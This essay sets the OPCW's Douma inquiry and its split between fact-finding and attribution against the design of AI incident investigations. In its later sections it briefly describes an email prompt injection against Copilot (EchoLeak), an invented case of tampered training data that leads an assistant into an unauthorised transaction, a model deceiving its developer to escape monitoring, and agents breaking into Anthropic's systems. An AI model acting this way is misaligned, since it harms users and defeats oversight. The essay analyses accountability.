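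The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a partisan document, alleged that someone had used the bodies of civilians to stage the attack. The Team saw no wounds in the videos to suggest that the victims had died in another kind of violence. It also estimated from the stiffness of the bodies that the victims had died no more than 9 to 16 hours before rescuers carried them out in the early hours of 8 April. That range includes several hours before the reported attack, so it cannot by itself show that the victims died in the building.

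If the German toxicologists were right about the cause of death, the deaths would need an explanation other than chlorine, and the case for staging would be much stronger. Someone could still have released chlorine in Douma, though. Whelan complained that the investigation had been biased. He says his letter took no position on whether a chemical attack had happened.

### The shortened draft

Whelan was the main author of a draft report of more than 100 pages, which included the toxicologists' opinion. The OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), a redacted draft from June of that year, appears to be the same document. Despite its title, its opening line describes the contents as "findings and conclusions". The OPCW released a 34-page interim report instead. Al-Bab says that senior officials held back the rest because important questions were still open, and that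 the Mission addressed most of the missing material in its final report.

Maté says officials tried to rush out a rewritten report that falsely claimed chemical weapons had been used, and that Whelan stopped it by protesting. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Whelan then confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed to the interim report. His agreement makes it hard to argue that the released interim report was fraudulent, but it does not resolve his complaints about the final report, which the Mission completed six months after he left.

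Supporters have also exaggerated what the draft said. The draft listed a non-chemical event as one possible explanation for the deaths and did not rule out a chemical attack, but Whelan himself reportedly claimed that it described Douma as "a non chemical-related event".

### The inquiry and the tribunal

The leak of Henderson's assessment led Arias to order an inquiry into breaches of confidentiality. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people, and the OPCW published their findings in February 2020. The investigators said that Henderson had not been a member of the Mission and had played a minor supporting role from its command post in Damascus. He had asked university professors to help with his study despite an instruction not to contact outsiders, and had given them a USB drive containing highly protected documents. The investigators also found that Whelan had discussed protected information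 with staff who did not need to know it. They had too little evidence to show that either man had sent the assessment to the website.

The inquiry did not test Henderson's engineering, but it noted that he had stopped supporting the Mission seven months before the final report and had not seen the work of the three outside experts. That is a reason to doubt his conclusion, but the OPCW could also have shown him the experts' work and asked whether it changed his mind. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reported that Arias told member states the two men were "not whistleblowers" but people whose views the evidence did not support.

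The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. He appealed to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. Late in 2025 the tribunal set aside the OPCW's decisions against him, but it did not decide what had happened in Douma. In *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a sympathetic account, Almassian says the tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly told Whelan what the charges were and had denied him due process. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 in moral damages, below the €350,000 he had first sought, and €2,000 in costs.

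Whelan still thinks the case confirms his wider complaint, because it forced the OPCW to disclose internal messages. In one, the Director-General's chief of cabinet passed on an instruction to "not engage with this person". Whelan notes that this official had represented France at the OPCW when France took part in the April 2018 air strikes. The official was a poor choice to control Whelan's access to Arias, though this does not show that anyone changed the evidence.

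### Use or attribution?

Al-Bab reports that when Henderson presented his assessment, the OPCW told him that it concerned responsibility for the attack and that he should give it to the Identification Team. In May 2019, the OPCW similarly told Russia that the question of whether the cylinders had fallen from an aircraft or someone had placed them by hand was "outside of the mandate and methodology" of the Mission.

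The Mission stayed within its mandate by not mentioning aircraft, but readers could easily infer that aircraft had dropped the cylinders. The Mission had asked three experts how the cylinders made the holes in the roofs, and its report referred to a "falling cylinder". Russia used the speeds in the report's charts to calculate drop heights of 45 to 180 metres. Little except an aircraft could have dropped a cylinder from so high above those roofs, and the opposition had no air force. Arab News concluded that delivery from the air effectively meant the OPCW held the Syrian air force responsible.

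In January 2023, the Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter from Dumayr airbase, operating under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders. The lifting lugs on the cylinders' frames faced the wrong way for an aircraft's external weapon racks, so a crew would have had to push the cylinders out of a cargo bay. The fixed fins made it very unlikely that anyone had fired them from an improvised cannon. Observers had also recorded 28 helicopter take-offs the day before the attack. Much of this evidence was new, but the Mission had already had to consider the central fact that the cylinders had fallen.

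The Mission had to consider how the cylinders got there because the answer also affects whether there was an attack at all. If people placed the cylinders by hand, they might have opened them to kill the residents, which would still be use of a chemical weapon. Or they might have staged an attack by arranging the cylinders around people who had died in some other way. Either possibility would point towards the fighters who controlled Douma, just as a fall from the air pointed towards the government. The OPCW had good reasons to be wary of Henderson's assessment, which was unauthorised and based on incomplete information. But the Mission could not soundly conclude that a chemical weapon had been used if it left this question to another body.

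The Identification Team was also poorly suited to handling a challenge to that finding. It could investigate only incidents in which the Mission had already found that chemical weapons were used. It had also not yet started work when Henderson wrote his assessment, which is dated 27 February 2019, two days before the Mission published its final report. The Team did later consider the assessment, and one of its four scenarios was that no chemical attack had occurred, but it published its answer almost four years after Henderson wrote the assessment.

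## Should AI incident investigations separate what happened from who is responsible?

Nobody seems to have proposed investigating AI incidents as the OPCW investigated chemical attacks in Syria, with one body confirming the event and another naming the perpetrator. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements and lists fact-finding missions among the OPCW's powers. It concludes from the Syrian case that enforcement can end in deadlock when it depends on the Security Council. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), borrows the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which one state can request at short notice and the inspected state cannot refuse.

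The case for separating fact-finding from responsibility in AI incident investigations rests mainly on the example of aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate AI incident reports from liability and set up independent investigation authorities. The paper adds that airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate institutions, and that without this division, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. But opinion varies. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that some researchers drew on aviation and nuclear power for ways to investigate AI accidents, and that several wanted a single outside body to handle auditing or incident response.

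The closest parallel to the OPCW comes from work on cyberattacks. Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, examined whether an international body should identify who was behind an attack, and cited the OPCW as an example of expert fact-finding. After the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, Britain identified the poison and twenty of its partners moved to expel Russian diplomats before the OPCW finished its work. Britain apparently wanted the OPCW involved more for its credibility than for its laboratory work. That supports independent fact-finding, but the body Shany and Schmitt considered would name the culprit, which the Mission could not do.

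### Two kinds of separation

Aviation and the OPCW keep different things apart. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that air accident investigators, who work on a no-blame basis, ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. They can examine the choices of a pilot, an airline or a regulator, but EU rules bar anyone from later using information from a major air accident investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims.

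The OPCW restricted the question instead, and left other bodies free to use the Mission's findings to assign blame.

Suppose an AI system deletes a hospital's records. A no-blame investigator could report that the developer had released an update without testing it, but the hospital could not use the investigator's evidence to sue. A body modelled on the Mission could confirm that an AI system had deleted the records, but someone else would have to examine the developer's role.

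### Would separation help investigators?

People speak more openly when nobody can use their answers against them. For this reason, many airlines and hospitals keep their internal safety teams separate from management and discipline. AI investigators would need the same openness because, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), developers hold most of the evidence and have poor incentives to share what they find.

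The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports, has asked developers and deployers to respond to incidents without offering them protection from liability. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that developers or deployers have responded to only 5.8% of new incidents since the database began recording official responses in 2023. Asking is therefore not enough, but we can't tell from this figure whether protection would lead more of them to respond.

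*AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what groups of AI systems do, with the same record available for both blame-free analysis and liability claims. That could work for automatic logs, which exist whether or not anyone trusts the investigator. It would work less well for what people tell investigators, because an engineer might not mention an ignored warning if the admission could be used in a liability claim.

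The argument for the OPCW's kind of separation is that it makes consent easier to get. Assad's refusal to let in the Identification Team, which assigns responsibility, suggests that the Mission's narrower question helped it gain access. But a government does not need an AI company's consent, because it can pass a law that requires access. The argument is stronger when the evidence is in another country.

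Rival states may also find it easier to agree on an investigation that will not name one of them as responsible. Russia still rejects attribution by the OPCW, as its envoy made clear in TASS's *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization's credibility*. But it also rejected the Mission's finding on Douma, which did not assign blame. Leaving out blame helped states create the Mission but did not make them accept its conclusions. It is also not always necessary for agreement, since in 1904 Britain and Russia authorised a commission of inquiry to apportion blame for an incident in the North Sea.

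Shany and Schmitt found that today's cyber powers had little interest in an international attribution body because they thought their own technical capacity, alliances and sanctions were enough. Countries with less capacity were more receptive. The United States and China might be just as unenthusiastic about an AI investigator, even one with a narrow mandate. The draft superintelligence treaty allows for this by having each of them run its own checks, using all the information that a shared technical body collects.

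Speed is a weaker argument for separation. Investigators can often confirm an event before they know who caused it, but the Mission sometimes took years just to confirm one. In an AI incident, the urgent task is to secure evidence before it disappears. That justifies sending an investigator early, but not forbidding the investigator from asking who was responsible.

The evidence on learning is better, but still thin. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. The researcher could identify them because public bodies had published detailed investigation reports, which are missing for most incidents in the database. This one case shows the value of a thorough public investigation, but it cannot show how much the no-blame rule contributed.

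### Can investigators leave out who was responsible?

At Douma, the Mission could not say whether the cylinders had fallen from the air without also suggesting who was responsible. AI investigators would often have the same problem. Ezell and colleagues studied AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. They trace incidents to the system's design and training, the task and information it receives, and errors in how it handles them. Most of these causes result from a choice by a developer, deployer, user or attacker.

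In May 2025, for example, a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who could not ask who made and approved the change would learn little about how to prevent a similar one. A no-blame investigator could ask both questions, so this objection counts mainly against the OPCW's model.

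It makes sense for aviation investigators to protect a pilot's testimony, but it is hard to justify the same protection for someone who sabotaged a system on purpose. Investigators may not know at first whether there was an attack. The Mission investigated allegations that someone had used a weapon, whereas an AI system can cause harm while working as its developer intended.

The question of who is responsible also has several parts. For cyber operations that an AI system starts, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, because answering one question does not answer the others. The Sino-European Expert Working Group's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution, and says that only legal attribution can establish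 that a state has committed a wrongful act. These distinctions suggest that technical investigators could work out whose system acted and leave legal responsibility to others. They would then go further than the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, whose mandate did not include identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks.

Separation can also delay or block accountability, as the nine-year delay over Kafr Zeita and the 2017 veto showed. But naming someone does not guarantee a remedy. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of 1,060 AI incidents involved some step to attribute responsibility, but only 15% involved a remedy such as compensation. Richards and colleagues also found that an identifiable company to blame did not reliably lead to accountability. Both studies rely mainly on public reports, so they could miss private settlements. Still, the results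 suggest that combining fact-finding and attribution in one body would leave much of the accountability problem unsolved.

### What evidence would an investigator need?

In an AI incident, much of the evidence is digital, and companies decide how long to keep it. Ezell and colleagues say investigators need:

- **Activity logs:** the user's requests, the outside information the agent received, its written reasoning and its actions.
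- **System documentation and access:** the exact version of the model, how the developer trained it and what had recently changed. After a serious incident, investigators may also need to run the system again.
- **Tool information:** which software and accounts the agent could use, what it did with them and any errors that followed.

Even complete logs have limits, because an agent's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. Logs may also be missing. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also agreed with some customers to store nothing by default. An investigator who started as late as the Identification Team did at Kafr Zeita might find no logs.

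EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, shows what outsiders can and cannot learn without this evidence. Researchers found that a malicious email could make the assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. But outsiders cannot tell from the public record why the assistant followed the email's instructions, so they cannot tell whether the fix is adequate.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use an invented case to show how conclusions change with access. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

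| Investigator | Evidence it can reach | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The model's internals and training data | Tampered training data led to the behaviour | High |
| The financial firm | Logs, instructions and stored documents | A suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the safety checks ran as configured | Medium |
| An outside regulator | Inputs, outputs and whatever the others provide | The assistant behaved harmfully, but the cause is unclear | Low |

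With so little access, the regulator can reach only the equivalent of a finding of use. The developer has also updated the model since the incident, so the regulator cannot examine the version that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an AI system's behaviour to the exact version and settings that produced it. Such a record would do part of what a chain of custody does for a chemical sample.

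In the example, the developer finds evidence against itself and cooperates, but a real developer might not. An independent investigator would therefore need the same access as the developer, whichever questions its mandate covered.

### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. High-risk systems must also record events automatically.

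The provider then has to investigate its own incident. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report the result. Public authorities may evaluate systems that present risks, which gives them some power to investigate. But they also enforce the Act, so, unlike air accident investigators, they are not separate from the process of assigning blame.

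California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers some events that have not hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

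None of these laws appears to create an independent body to investigate AI incidents in general. In transport, however, Winfield and colleagues note that the US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated crashes involving Tesla's semi-automated cars and Uber's autonomous test vehicle.

### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access.

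Cathedral and Anthropic agree that Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's internal systems. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which relays a report by The Washington Post, says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic said they did not reach source code, users' conversations with Claude or the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, had blocked the access the same day, and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. An outside investigator with both companies' logs could check how much data the agents reached and when Anthropic noticed them, but how serious the intrusion was would remain partly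 a matter of judgement.

Cathedral announced the intruder's identity, so a separate attribution body would have almost nothing to do. It is less clear who is responsible for what. Cathedral ran the agents, Anthropic was responsible for protecting its data, and the suppliers of the business software may share responsibility for its flaws. If the agents went further than Cathedral's staff intended, an investigator would also need to see the agents' instructions.

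Anthropic says Cathedral broke the terms of its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws within set limits. Cathedral says it followed research standards, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Both statements could be true, since they refer to different rules. A court would have to decide whether anyone broke the law, and it would need many of the same facts, including what the programme allowed and when the agents stopped.

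On the facts Anthropic has confirmed, the intrusion would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California law, because the agents did not reach the weights and nobody was hurt. An investigator who relied on the state's mandatory reports might never hear of a case like this.

### Dissent and confidentiality

Investigators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced the dismissal of three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that the company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

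The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The dismissal of the OpenAI researchers somewhat resembles the OPCW's treatment of Whelan and Henderson, which also mixed a dispute over confidentiality with one over dissent. But the two inspectors worked for the investigating organisation and challenged how it had handled a particular attack. The OpenAI researchers were more like employees at an inspected site, because they worked for a company whose models outsiders were evaluating. Their dismissal does not appear to have concerned the findings of an incident investigation.

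Investigators and company employees therefore need different protections. Investigators need a way to record disagreement in the final report. The Mission's final report did not include the German toxicologists' opinion. Employees need a safe way to talk to investigators. The EU's whistleblower protections cover people who report infringements of the AI Act, but an engineer who wants to explain a near miss may have no infringement to report.
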